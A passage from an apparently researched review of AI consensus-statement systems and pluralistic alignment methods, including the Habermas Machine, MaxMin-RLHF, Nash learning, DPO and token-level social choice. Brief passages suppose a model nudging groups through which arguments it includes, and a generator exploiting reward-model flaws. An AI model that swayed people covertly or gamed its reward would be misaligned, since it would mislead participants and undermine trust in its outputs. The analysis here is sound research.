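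Ordinary prediction errors could even explain the result that was the opposite of what was expected. Suppose five people like a statement equally, and the predictions of their ratings have independent errors with a standard deviation of one point. The standard deviation is then about 0.45 for the mean of the five predictions and about 0.67 for the lowest prediction. If the candidate statements differ mainly in how much everybody likes them, the mean is the more reliable guide, even for a designer who cares only about the lowest true rating.

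The experiment may also have been too small. The other evaluations account for 1,396 of the 1,687 evaluation participants, which would leave about 290 for this one. Counting how often the three functions chose the same statement would help distinguish these explanations. If they nearly always agreed, a larger experiment of the same kind would find little. If they often disagreed and the ratings were still similar, the predictions would be the more likely problem.

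The null result means that a designer can't protect dissenters just by switching to an egalitarian welfare function, though the choice of function may still matter in some cases. The predictions also have to be good enough to identify the dissenters, and the generator has to produce something they would accept.

### The simulated election

The Habermas Machine replaced the welfare function with a simulated election based on predicted rankings. Tessler and colleagues evaluated its parts with 1,692 people in 349 groups, who completed 1,047 rounds of discussion. In their 2026 paper, they report that the election was the part most responsible for the strong endorsement of the machine's statements, but they give no effect sizes.

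This seems to conflict with the 2022 result, in which fine-tuning raised average agreement more than reranking did, but the reward models were different. The Habermas Machine's reward model had 1.4 billion parameters, against 70 billion in 2022, but it was trained on participants' direct rankings of statements, with data from 2,473 people. The earlier team had 1,028 reliable participants and inferred preferences from separate ratings. If the newer data improved the model's predictions, that may explain why an election was more useful.

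The measured benefit of each part could also depend on the order in which researchers add them. The 2022 evaluations tested reranking only with a fine-tuned generator, not a prompted one. If a prompted model's statements vary more in quality, selecting among 16 of them might recover much of the benefit of fine-tuning. The reward model had also already selected some of the 2022 generator's training statements, so part of the benefit the table shows for fine-tuning may come from selection.

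The version of the system that people prefer can change within a discussion. *habermas machine* describes one session, on compulsory voting, in which participants compared statements from four versions that differed in whether they used fine-tuning and the election. The full machine's statement won the first round. After the critiques, the statement from the fine-tuned generator without the election won. All the revised statements were very similar by then, so choosing among them could make little difference.

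Removing the election removes both the individual predictions and the voting rule, so this comparison can't show which of them people benefited from. The 2022 null result is more direct evidence about the rule. It suggests that the predictions matter more than which rule is used, at least for the three rules tested.

Other evidence supports the idea that good predictions require training on real preferences. The small reward model described earlier outperformed a much larger prompted model. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* reports that fine-tuned models predicted Brazilian voters' choices between policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. The models were more accurate than a rule that assumes people always support their own side's policies.

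But the predictions were more accurate for people who were younger, liberal or more educated. In a simulated election, their predicted votes would match their real preferences more often than other people's would. The models in the Brazilian study date from 2024 or earlier and mostly used demographic details and past choices, so the gap in accuracy might be different for a system that uses people's written opinions.

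### Against human mediators

The Habermas Machine's best-known result comes from a comparison with human mediators. Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 participants in 75 groups of about six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and paid them a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The other members then ranked the mediator's statement against the machine's.

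Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent. The machine's statements also had 36 per cent higher odds of a better endorsement rating and 54 per cent higher odds of a better quality rating.

The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' averaged 105. People tended to rate longer statements higher, but the machine's statements still received higher endorsement after the researchers controlled for length. Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. They were also less likely to think that the machine's statements expressed the writer's own opinion than that the mediators' did.

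The same judges found no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The paper's opening summary is more favourable, listing perceived fairness among the machine's advantages. The machine therefore seems to outperform humans more in writing and in accuracy about the majority than in attention to dissenters.

The human mediators were also limited, because they came from the same pool as the other participants, weren't professionals, and had only a few minutes to write. Neither they nor the machine could revise a statement after critiques. The machine gives more weight to the minority at that stage, and an experienced mediator might also do well there. The experiment shows that a machine can write an acceptable statement in seconds, which ordinary people find difficult to do even with training and an incentive.

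### Whether groups moved closer together

A group could like its statement and remain just as divided. To check, Tessler and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with the original proposal before and after the whole session. They then calculated

group agreement = |share who agree − share who disagree|

On this measure, a group of five scores 20 points if it splits 3 to 2, 60 if it splits 4 to 1, and 100 if it is unanimous.

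Group agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main sets of participants. When one person in a group of five joins the majority, the score rises by 40 points, so an average gain of eight points equals one such change in every five discussions. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent in the first set, with similar increases in the others.

Participants' own accounts also suggest modest movement. They said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30 per cent of rounds and hadn't changed in 60 per cent. Even so, in two thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the best expression of their current view. Some people apparently thought the statement expressed their existing view better than their own paragraph did.

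Reading other people's opinions might have been enough to cause the convergence. Tessler and colleagues tested this with 372 more people in 75 groups, who rated each other's opinions but never saw a group statement. Group agreement changed by about minus half a point, which is indistinguishable from zero.

That control shows that exposure alone doesn't fully explain the result, but it also omits the critiques, so these participants spent less time reconsidering the question. It also differs from an ordinary discussion because participants couldn't reply to each other, so the experiment can't show whether the machine reduces division more than a good conversation would.

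The effect may come from having a written statement that combines the group's views, whether a person or a machine writes it. In the experiment with human mediators, views converged by a similar amount in the rounds that the human won. *habermas machine* also reports that human and AI mediation raised group agreement about equally.

### Text that leans to the minority, people who lean to the majority

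After critiques, the Habermas Machine's statements gave the minority somewhat more weight (0.36) than its share of the group (0.29), as described earlier. On the researchers' scale from disagreement to agreement, 96 per cent of group statements were literal compromises, falling between the most extreme opinions in the group.

On balance, however, the participants moved toward the majority. The side that began as the majority gained supporters in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, compared with 20 to 26 per cent for the side that began as the minority. The two findings are compatible. People in the minority may find it easier to accept the majority's conclusion once the statement includes their concerns. They may also notice that they are outnumbered and give way.

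Tessler and colleagues tested whether the machine was swaying people. If it were, groups that saw more statements on the majority's side should have moved further towards the majority, but they found no reliable relationship. The control group is also some evidence against simple conformity, since its members could also see how many people disagreed with them and didn't converge.

The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. All the groups discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions, so the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They did on five questions, although the evidence was weaker for three of them. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51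 per cent. More people also favoured encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions, but views on Brexit didn't change.

Groups' views may have shifted in the same direction because people found the same arguments convincing, or because the model nudged every group that way. The researchers again checked whether groups moved further when the model's statements leaned further to one side, and found no reliable link. But this measure captures only a statement's overall position, so it might not detect a model that influences people by choosing which arguments to include.

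### Whether consensus is the right goal

All these measures treat more agreement as better. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whether it is morally inclusive. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, after whom the machine is named, held that people should settle public questions by exchanging reasons under fair conditions. Zaghouani (2026) summarises the objection in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*: Habermas didn't argue that deliberation should be organised around consensus. A system that optimises for consensus may therefore interfere with people's freedom to work out their own positions together.

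In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra makes the related complaint that the 2024 experiments measured agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to trust, respect or understand each other. Without those measures, a compromise in wording could hide an unresolved conflict. Sætra also thinks that people may examine a statement less critically if they assume a machine is neutral.

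Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism in the 2024 paper. They argued that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view, and that people may endorse it as the fair outcome of a process even if they don't fully share its position. They called this a form of "settled disagreement". For example, a statement could say that a group supports road pricing in principle but is divided over who should be exempt. Everyone could rate it highly, and it would still describe the division accurately.

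The reply shows that endorsement and pluralism are compatible, but it probably doesn't describe most of what happened in the experiments. The endorsement question asked people whether they personally agreed with the statement, not whether it was fair. In two thirds of rounds, participants also said that the final statement expressed their current view best. Those answers suggest that participants agreed with the content, or at least believed they did. The training doesn't specifically reward a statement for recording a disagreement, so the machine will record one only when that makes the statement more popular.

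Sætra's complaint about missing measures remains valid. Tessler and colleagues (2026) accept that private mediation may do little to build trust and empathy, and say it is an open question whether a proposal can last without them. Trust and empathy may matter less to a group that must agree on the text of a contract than to neighbours who have to live with the result.

Zaghouani's remedy is for every statement the system writes to include a line naming unresolved conflicts of values. Participants could also trace each clause to the opinions behind it and challenge it if it misrepresented them. The proposal is only a design, so there is no evidence yet on whether people would use these powers or whether naming a conflict would make it easier to live with.

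### Bridging statements for political parties

The second study in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* measures representation directly instead of average agreement. It tests whether a generated statement can reflect the range of views inside a political party better than the party's own press release. The participants were language-model agents standing in for 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties. Each agent drew on a structured record of one lawmaker's votes, speeches and other documents from 2003 to 2023.

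The agents considered 12 proposals that later went to a popular vote. For each party and proposal, the procedure had these steps:

1. Each agent wrote a position that matched the lawmaker's recorded vote.
2. A mediator model read the positions and wrote four candidate statements of at most 200 tokens.
3. Every agent commented on each candidate, and the system turned its one-sentence verdict into a rating from 1 to 5.
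4. The mediator received the comments on the candidate with the highest mean rating and wrote four more, for five rounds in all.

The system thus selected statements by a utilitarian rule, but the evaluation measured coverage, the share of factions whose mean rating was at least 3.75. The factions grouped each party's agents by how the lawmakers had voted, and a faction of two counted as much as a faction of five.

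The table shows how often, after five rounds, the generated statements reliably covered more factions than the press release. The author repeated the comparison with ratings based on lawmakers' speeches about the proposals themselves. The last column shows the correlation between the two kinds of rating for the press releases, where 1 is perfect.

| Party | Proposals with better coverage | With speech-based ratings | Correlation |
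|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | not reported |

The generated statements did better in 47 of 62 cases with the first kind of rating and 29 of 42 with the second. The results are most credible for the Social Democrats and the Greens, where the two kinds of rating agree reasonably well. For the Centre and the Swiss People's Party, the low correlations suggest that the agents may not represent the lawmakers' views well enough to judge any statement. The Liberals' result depends heavily on which kind of rating is used.

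The comparison also favours the generated statements. The mediator revised them in response to comments from the agents that later scored them, while the press releases were not revised this way. The evaluation averages over all four candidates in a round, which removes the advantage of picking the winner but not that of four rounds of feedback. Press releases are also written for other purposes, such as persuading voters and presenting a united party.

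The study also tested other ways of organising the agents. When each agent wrote its own candidate without a mediator, coverage was lower than with a central mediator in all three parties tested. In HABERMOLT, by contrast, statements written by users' agents beat those from a central model, although its agents had weeks to add and rank candidates. In another arrangement, a separate mediator first summarised each faction, much like the proposal to combine large groups in stages. This improved coverage for the Greens and the Centre but reduced it for the other parties tested, so working in stages doesn't reliably protect small factions.

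A statement with high coverage may not show readers that there is a disagreement. In one example, the Centre's press release opposed a national climate fund because of its cost, the risk of higher taxes and the money already spent on climate policy. The generated statement also opposed the fund, and added concerns about centralisation and the burden on cantons. It used "we" throughout and mentioned no disagreement within the party. The author acknowledges that such a statement can hide disputes voters need to know about, and suggests that future versions give the party's recommendation and then list the points on which its lawmakers disagree. No one has tested whether the factions would still feel represented by that kind of statement.

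## Training or searching for group welfare directly

The consensus systems in the earlier sections apply a welfare function or a voting rule to finished statements, so they can't select a compromise that the generator never wrote. Sampling more candidates reduces the chance of missing one. Developers can also train the generator on the group's objective, or use that objective to choose each token as the generator writes.

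### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a generator to do as well as possible for whichever group of raters likes its responses least. They first learn several reward models, one per group, with a standard statistical procedure called expectation–maximisation. It alternates between estimating which group each rater belongs to and refitting each group's reward model to its members' labels. They then train a single generator, π, on the objective

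max over π of [ min over k of E(r_k(x, y)) − β · KL(π, π_start) ]

Here r_k is the reward model for group k, and E averages over the prompts x and the generator's responses y. The KL term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Because the objective uses averages, the best generator may mix responses. In the earlier five-person example, three people support a policy (response A), two oppose it (B), and everyone values a compromise (C) at 0.8. Without the penalty, max-min training makes the generator always answer C. If C didn't exist, the generator would give A and B half the time each, giving each side an expected utility of 0.5. It would do the same with 99 supporters and one opponent, because the objective doesn't depend on group size. The objective also averages over prompts, so a group can do badly on one topic if it does well on others.

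*MPO* (2025) identifies two practical problems with this method. Competing objectives make training unstable, and it is expensive to train several reward models and then run reinforcement learning against all of them. *MPO* instead mixes models after training. The mathematics suggests why this can work. The ideal max-min generator gives each response a probability proportional to

π_start(y) · e^((λ₁r₁(y) + … + λ_K r_K(y)) / β)

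where the weights λ add up to one and only the worst-off groups have positive weights. If developers have already trained a separate generator for each group with the same penalty, multiplying those generators' probabilities, each raised to the power of its group's weight, gives the same result. They still have to find the weights.

A more basic problem is that the minimum depends on each group's zero point, which can't be determined from comparisons. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that, under mild conditions, the only rules that always give the same answer for the same comparisons are weighted sums of the groups' rewards. This excludes both the minimum and the Nash product. Max-min training therefore needs something besides comparisons to fix each group's zero point, such as ratings against a common standard.

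### Nash learning and majority cycles

A reward model has to put all responses in a single order, even when majorities go round in a circle. Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by training on the win rates themselves. Its name comes from the Nash equilibrium in game theory and has nothing to do with Nash welfare. Imagine a game in which two players each submit a generator, and the winner is the one whose response a random rater prefers. Nash learning looks for the generator with the best chance of winning against its toughest opponent:

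max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, the solution is a maximal lottery. The seven voters in the section on voting rules preferred P to Q by 5 to 2, Q to R by 5 to 2, and R to P by 4 to 3. Their maximal lottery picks P with probability 3/7, Q with 1/7 and R with 3/7. Against an opponent who always plays P, the lottery wins by one vote when it draws R and loses by three when it draws Q. It draws R three times as often as Q, so the gains and losses cancel. They also cancel against Q and against R, so no opponent has an advantage over the lottery.

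The Schulze method and the pooled reward would both choose P every time. R has the lowest Borda score of the three, but it gets as large a share of the lottery as P because it is the only response that beats P.

A language model can produce too many responses to list, so developers approximate the equilibrium through self-play, in which the generator trains against responses from its own earlier versions. They also penalize the generator for moving away from the starting model. Halpern and colleagues report that, under this penalty, Nash learning keeps its optimal distortion guarantee relative to the best generator that stays equally close to the starting model. The pooled reward has no comparable guarantee.

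If one response beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery always picks it. In the five-person example, when people always choose the response they value more, A beats both B and C by 3 to 2. Nash learning then gives A every time, although Nash welfare favours C. When people choose less reliably (η = 1), C beats both A and B, and Nash learning gives C.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that when slightly more than half the raters prefer one of two responses, both Nash learning and RLHF without a penalty produce it every time. A tiny shift in opinion can then make the generator always produce the other response instead. Kim and colleagues want each response to appear at least roughly in proportion to the share of raters who like it best.

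Picking a random rater and giving that person's favourite response would produce each response in exact proportion to the number of raters who favour it, but pairwise win rates don't always determine those numbers. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise contest is a tie, and the favourites are A and C. Every contest is also a tie if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, but then the favourites are B and C.

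Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares are compatible with the win rates. A response can't be the favourite of more people than vote for it in its worst contest, so its lowest win rate is an upper limit on its share. In the seven-person example, these limits are 3/7 for P and 2/7 each for Q and R. They add up to one, so they must be the true shares. Usually the limits leave a range of possible shares.

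The method also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, and a setting lets developers move gradually from proportional shares towards the majority's choice. However, it defines proportionality by first choices alone, so a compromise that everyone ranks second isn't guaranteed any share, however much people like it.

### Direct training and raters who disagree

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model altogether. In the ideal solution to reinforcement learning with a penalty, the gap between two responses' rewards equals

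h = β log(π(y) / π_start(y)) − β log(π(y′) / π_start(y′))

DPO substitutes h for the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the generator until it fits the comparisons. If all raters have the same rewards, this gives the same result as fitting a reward model first.

When raters differ, developers might want h to equal the average of their reward gaps. But the share of votes a response gets is the average of σ(gap) over raters, and this generally differs from σ of the average gap. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO consequently follows the Borda count. They give an example with three equally common types of reader who choose between summaries of different lengths:

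| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third type | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it wins about 50.3 per cent of its comparisons with either of the others, so DPO favours it. Two weak preferences outweigh one strong one, as in the earlier examples of pooled rewards.

Getting two labels from each rater allows a partial correction. For small differences between raters, the vote share is approximately

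σ(average gap) + ½ · σ″(average gap) · variance of the gaps

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. DPO uses only the first term. Shirali and colleagues train an extra model on pairs of labels from the same person to estimate the variance, then add the second term. In their experiments, the correction worked better when they made it stronger than the formula suggests. They also prove that no standard estimator can recover the variance from anonymous labels.

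More data allows an exact solution, but at a surprising cost. Suppose one rater of each type labels every pair of responses. With n types, the probability that all of them choose y is the product of their individual probabilities, and likewise for y′. Since σ(t)/σ(−t) = e^t, the ratio of those two products is

e^(gap₁ + … + gapₙ) = e^(n × average gap)

When all raters choose the same response in a pair, the odds that they chose y therefore depend only on the average gap. Developers can train on those pairs with the loss −log σ(n · h), where y is the response everyone chose. As the data grow, the generator will approach the one that is best for the average rater. The method works because raters sometimes choose against their own preferences. If they never did, developers could not infer from unanimous choices how strongly anyone felt.

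The method discards every pair on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that leads to the right generator must ignore those pairs. The proof assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the loss depends on the responses only through the probabilities that the trained and starting models give them.

If ten types were each equally likely to choose y or y′, they would all agree on only one pair in 512. If five types each had a 90 per cent chance of choosing y and the other five a 90 per cent chance of choosing y′, they would all agree on about one pair in 85,000. The method would therefore learn most slowly about the questions on which people disagree most.

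Training a separate reward model for each type avoids this waste, because every label helps fit the model of the type that gave it. This is a strong argument for separate models, although they need more compute and storage. Developers can average the models' scores and train the generator on the result, but the average still gives more weight to types that choose more consistently.

### A reward for every token

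A system can consult the group's members while it writes, instead of training a generator for the group. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Carter Blair and Kate Larson treat writing as a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of sequential decisions, in which each decision is about the next token.

Each person is represented by a language model that has their opinion in its prompt and the task of writing from their viewpoint. Another model, which sees everyone's opinions, proposes a few possible next tokens. The probability that person i's model gives to a token is that person's reward for it. Multiplying these probabilities over a whole statement gives the person's utility:

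Uᵢ(statement) = πᵢ(token 1) × πᵢ(token 2 | token 1) × …

In the example, one person wants solar power and the other wants nuclear power. The statement begins "We should", and each phrase counts as a single step in the table.

| Continuation | Solar supporter | Nuclear supporter | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| invest in clean energy, with a diverse portfolio | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.56 |
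| go nuclear | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| invest in clean energy, prioritising solar | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.14 |
| wait and see | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The diverse portfolio is best for both people. The table also shows that their models agree about investing in clean energy but disagree about what comes next. A reward model that scores only complete statements doesn't provide this information.

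The utilities rest on the assumption that people agree with statements to which their models assign high probability. Blair and Larson checked this with data from 42 people who had written about abortion and rated five statements each. The model's probabilities, adjusted for length, predicted ratings better when the prompt included more of a person's opinion, but the correlation was fairly low even with the full opinion.

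### Lotteries that no coalition would reject

The first of their two methods produces a lottery over statements. The aim is a lottery in the core, a concept from game theory. Imagine that any coalition of people may leave and take its proportional share of the probability with it, so that two people out of five control 40 per cent. A lottery p is in the core if no coalition S could use its share to do better. Formally, there is no other lottery p′ for which

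(|S| / n) · Uᵢ(p′) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for everyone in S

with a strict inequality for at least one member.

In the five-person example without C, always giving A is outside the core, because A's two opponents get nothing and could get 0.4 each by leaving with their 40 per cent share and choosing B. The even split that max-min training produces is also outside the core, because A's three supporters get 0.5 each and could get 0.6 from their own share. A lottery with 60 per cent A and 40 per cent B gives each side exactly what it could get alone, so nobody gains by leaving. It also maximises Nash welfare.

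This is true in general. At the maximum of the Nash product, shifting a little probability to any other lottery p′ can't increase the product, which means that

U₁(p′)/U₁(p) + … + Uₙ(p′)/Uₙ(p) ≤ n

If a coalition could do better alone, each member's ratio would be at least n/|S|, and at least one would be higher. Their ratios would then add up to more than n, which contradicts the inequality.

Once the system has the best lottery, it can write a statement one token at a time. Suppose statements beginning "We should" have a total probability of 0.6 and those beginning "We should ban" have 0.3. After "We should", the system writes "ban" half the time. Blair and Larson prove that choosing each token this way reproduces the lottery exactly.

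The difficulty is that even two options at each of 50 steps produce about 10¹⁵ possible statements. The system can shorten the tree by choosing several tokens at once, and the resulting lottery is in the core of the statements that remain. But if this removes a statement that everybody likes, the loss of Nash welfare can be arbitrarily large. The core guarantee also applies only before a statement is drawn from the lottery, so someone may still get a statement they reject.

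### Searching for one statement

A group that needs a single text can't use a lottery. The second method searches for the statement with the highest utility for the worst-off person, or equivalently the highest

min over i of Σₜ log πᵢ(tokenₜ | earlier tokens)

Choosing the best token at each step tends to produce evasive text, since a vague word is rarely anyone's worst option. Blair and Larson try two alternatives. Lookahead explores every short continuation before choosing the next token, so it can include a contentious phrase that a later qualification makes acceptable. Beam search keeps several partial statements and extends the most promising. In both cases, a language model then polishes the result.

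The comparison of these methods used three questions from the Habermas Machine's data. Each statement's score was its perplexity under the model of the person it suits least, where lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means this person's model gave the tokens a typical probability of one in four.

| Method | Average perplexity for the worst-off person |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Lookahead | 4.18 |
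| Best of 4 samples | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine rebuilt on Llama 3.1 8B | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statements | 15.69 |

No participants rated the beam search statements, so the result doesn't establish that people would prefer them. The search and the evaluation used the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, so beam search directly optimised the evaluation measure. The original Habermas Machine's statements came from a fine-tuned Chinchilla, and Llama may assign them lower probability simply because of their style.

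A broader comparison in the paper's appendix is less favourable to search. Gemma 2 9B wrote statements on five questions, and the comparison used three measures. Two were the worst-off person's perplexity, computed with Gemma and with Llama. For the third, GPT-4.1 ranked six statements on behalf of each person, and the table gives the worst rank assigned for any person, averaged over the runs.

| Method | Perplexity, Gemma | Perplexity, Llama | Worst rank, GPT-4.1 |
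|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 samples | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best of 5 samples | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Habermas Machine, 5 candidates | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Reranking 50 samples was best on every measure. Beam search beat the best of five samples on Gemma's scores, which had guided the search, but not on Llama's, so part of its advantage seems specific to the scoring model. In GPT-4.1's ranking, the Habermas Machine was close to beam search and slightly ahead of lookahead. Keeping eight partial statements instead of four made beam search worse on all three measures, probably because it discards statements that start badly but would have ended well.

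Scoring statements by likelihood may also favor generic writing. In a single test using 41 people's opinions on how to improve an American county, beam search had a perplexity of 3.29 and the rebuilt Habermas Machine 14.08. The beam search statement called for affordable housing, better public transport, mental health services and an inclusive community. The Habermas Machine's statement included traffic cameras, arts education, tenants' rights and support for refugees. A resident could reasonably prefer the more specific text even if it is less predictable to a language model.

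Blair and Larson recommend that, until researchers understand the methods better, groups treat the output as material for discussion and not as a binding decision. Their most useful result may be the lottery's formal guarantee, which sampling and voting lack. But the guarantee's value depends on how accurate the utilities are, and the model that proposes the tokens still determines the options.

### A slate instead of one statement

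Generative Social Choice, which Fish and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives a group several statements and aims for proportional representation. If 100 people get five statements, any 20 people with similar views should have a statement that represents their views.

The procedure builds the slate one statement at a time. It asks a language model for a statement that 20 of the people would all like, judged by how much the least satisfied of the 20 likes it. It adds the statement to the slate, sets those 20 people aside and repeats with the rest. If 60 people support a policy and 40 oppose it, with no compromise that both sides like, three statements go to supporters and two to opponents. As in the core, a group's influence depends on its size, but everybody sees the whole slate and the result doesn't depend on a random draw.

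Blair and Larson object that the method's guarantee assumes the language model finds the best statement for each group. In practice, a developer writes a prompt that describes the goal, and nobody can see which trade-offs the model makes or which parts of the opinions it emphasises. A slate also doesn't settle what the group should do, so it is better suited to reporting public opinion than to making a decision.

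### A jury that changes over time

A generator trained for the group's welfare reflects the preferences of the people who rated its training data, so developers must retrain it if opinions change. Freedman's proposed system, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, instead replaces the people whose preferences guide the generator's output, without retraining it.

A language model writes a varied set of candidate responses. A jury of individual reward models then ranks the candidates, and a voting rule picks the winner. Each reward model is a weighted combination of the same components. New participants can join the pool of jurors later, after comparing a small set of responses. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting because near-copies of a response don't split its support. This rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices.

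To test the system on changing values, Freedman simulated jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Each juror weighted six moral concerns, including care, equality, authority and purity. After 20 comparisons per juror, the fitted reward models ranked between 86 and 91 per cent of response pairs in the same order as the juror's true weights. Juries of 30 then voted on responses to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft.

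When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. With jurors from all three centuries, they agreed on only one of three questions. On gender equality and marriage, the sixteenth-century jury's favourite won most often under instant-runoff and plurality voting, while the twentieth-century jury's favourite won most often under Borda and Copeland. The sixteenth-century jurors agreed with one another the most, so they probably concentrated their first choices on one response. Borda and Copeland also counted lower preferences, which helped the response from the middle period, the twentieth century.

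Freedman set the weights by hand to match broad assumptions about each century, so the experiment shows how the system behaves but isn't evidence about past or future opinion. It does suggest that the choice of rule matters more when a jury is diverse, which is when a group most needs a voting rule.

How long should a juror serve? Freedman analyses a jury made up of everyone recruited in the last ω periods, N people at a time. If the population's values move by at most δ per period, the distance between the jury's values and the current population's is at most

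estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ / 2

The last term is the error from outdated jurors, who joined (ω − 1)/2 periods ago on average. A longer window increases this term but reduces the sampling error by making the jury larger. With six components, however, the expected rate implies that halving the sampling error takes more than 32 times as many jurors, so recruiting a larger jury is an inefficient way to track a population closely.

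Freedman also suggests that a varied jury would be harder for a generator to exploit than a single reward model, because a response that exploits one juror's flaws would still need votes from the rest. Nobody has tested this, and the jurors are less independent than the description implies because they all use the same components. If one component gives confident nonsense a high score, every juror with a positive weight on that component makes the same mistake.
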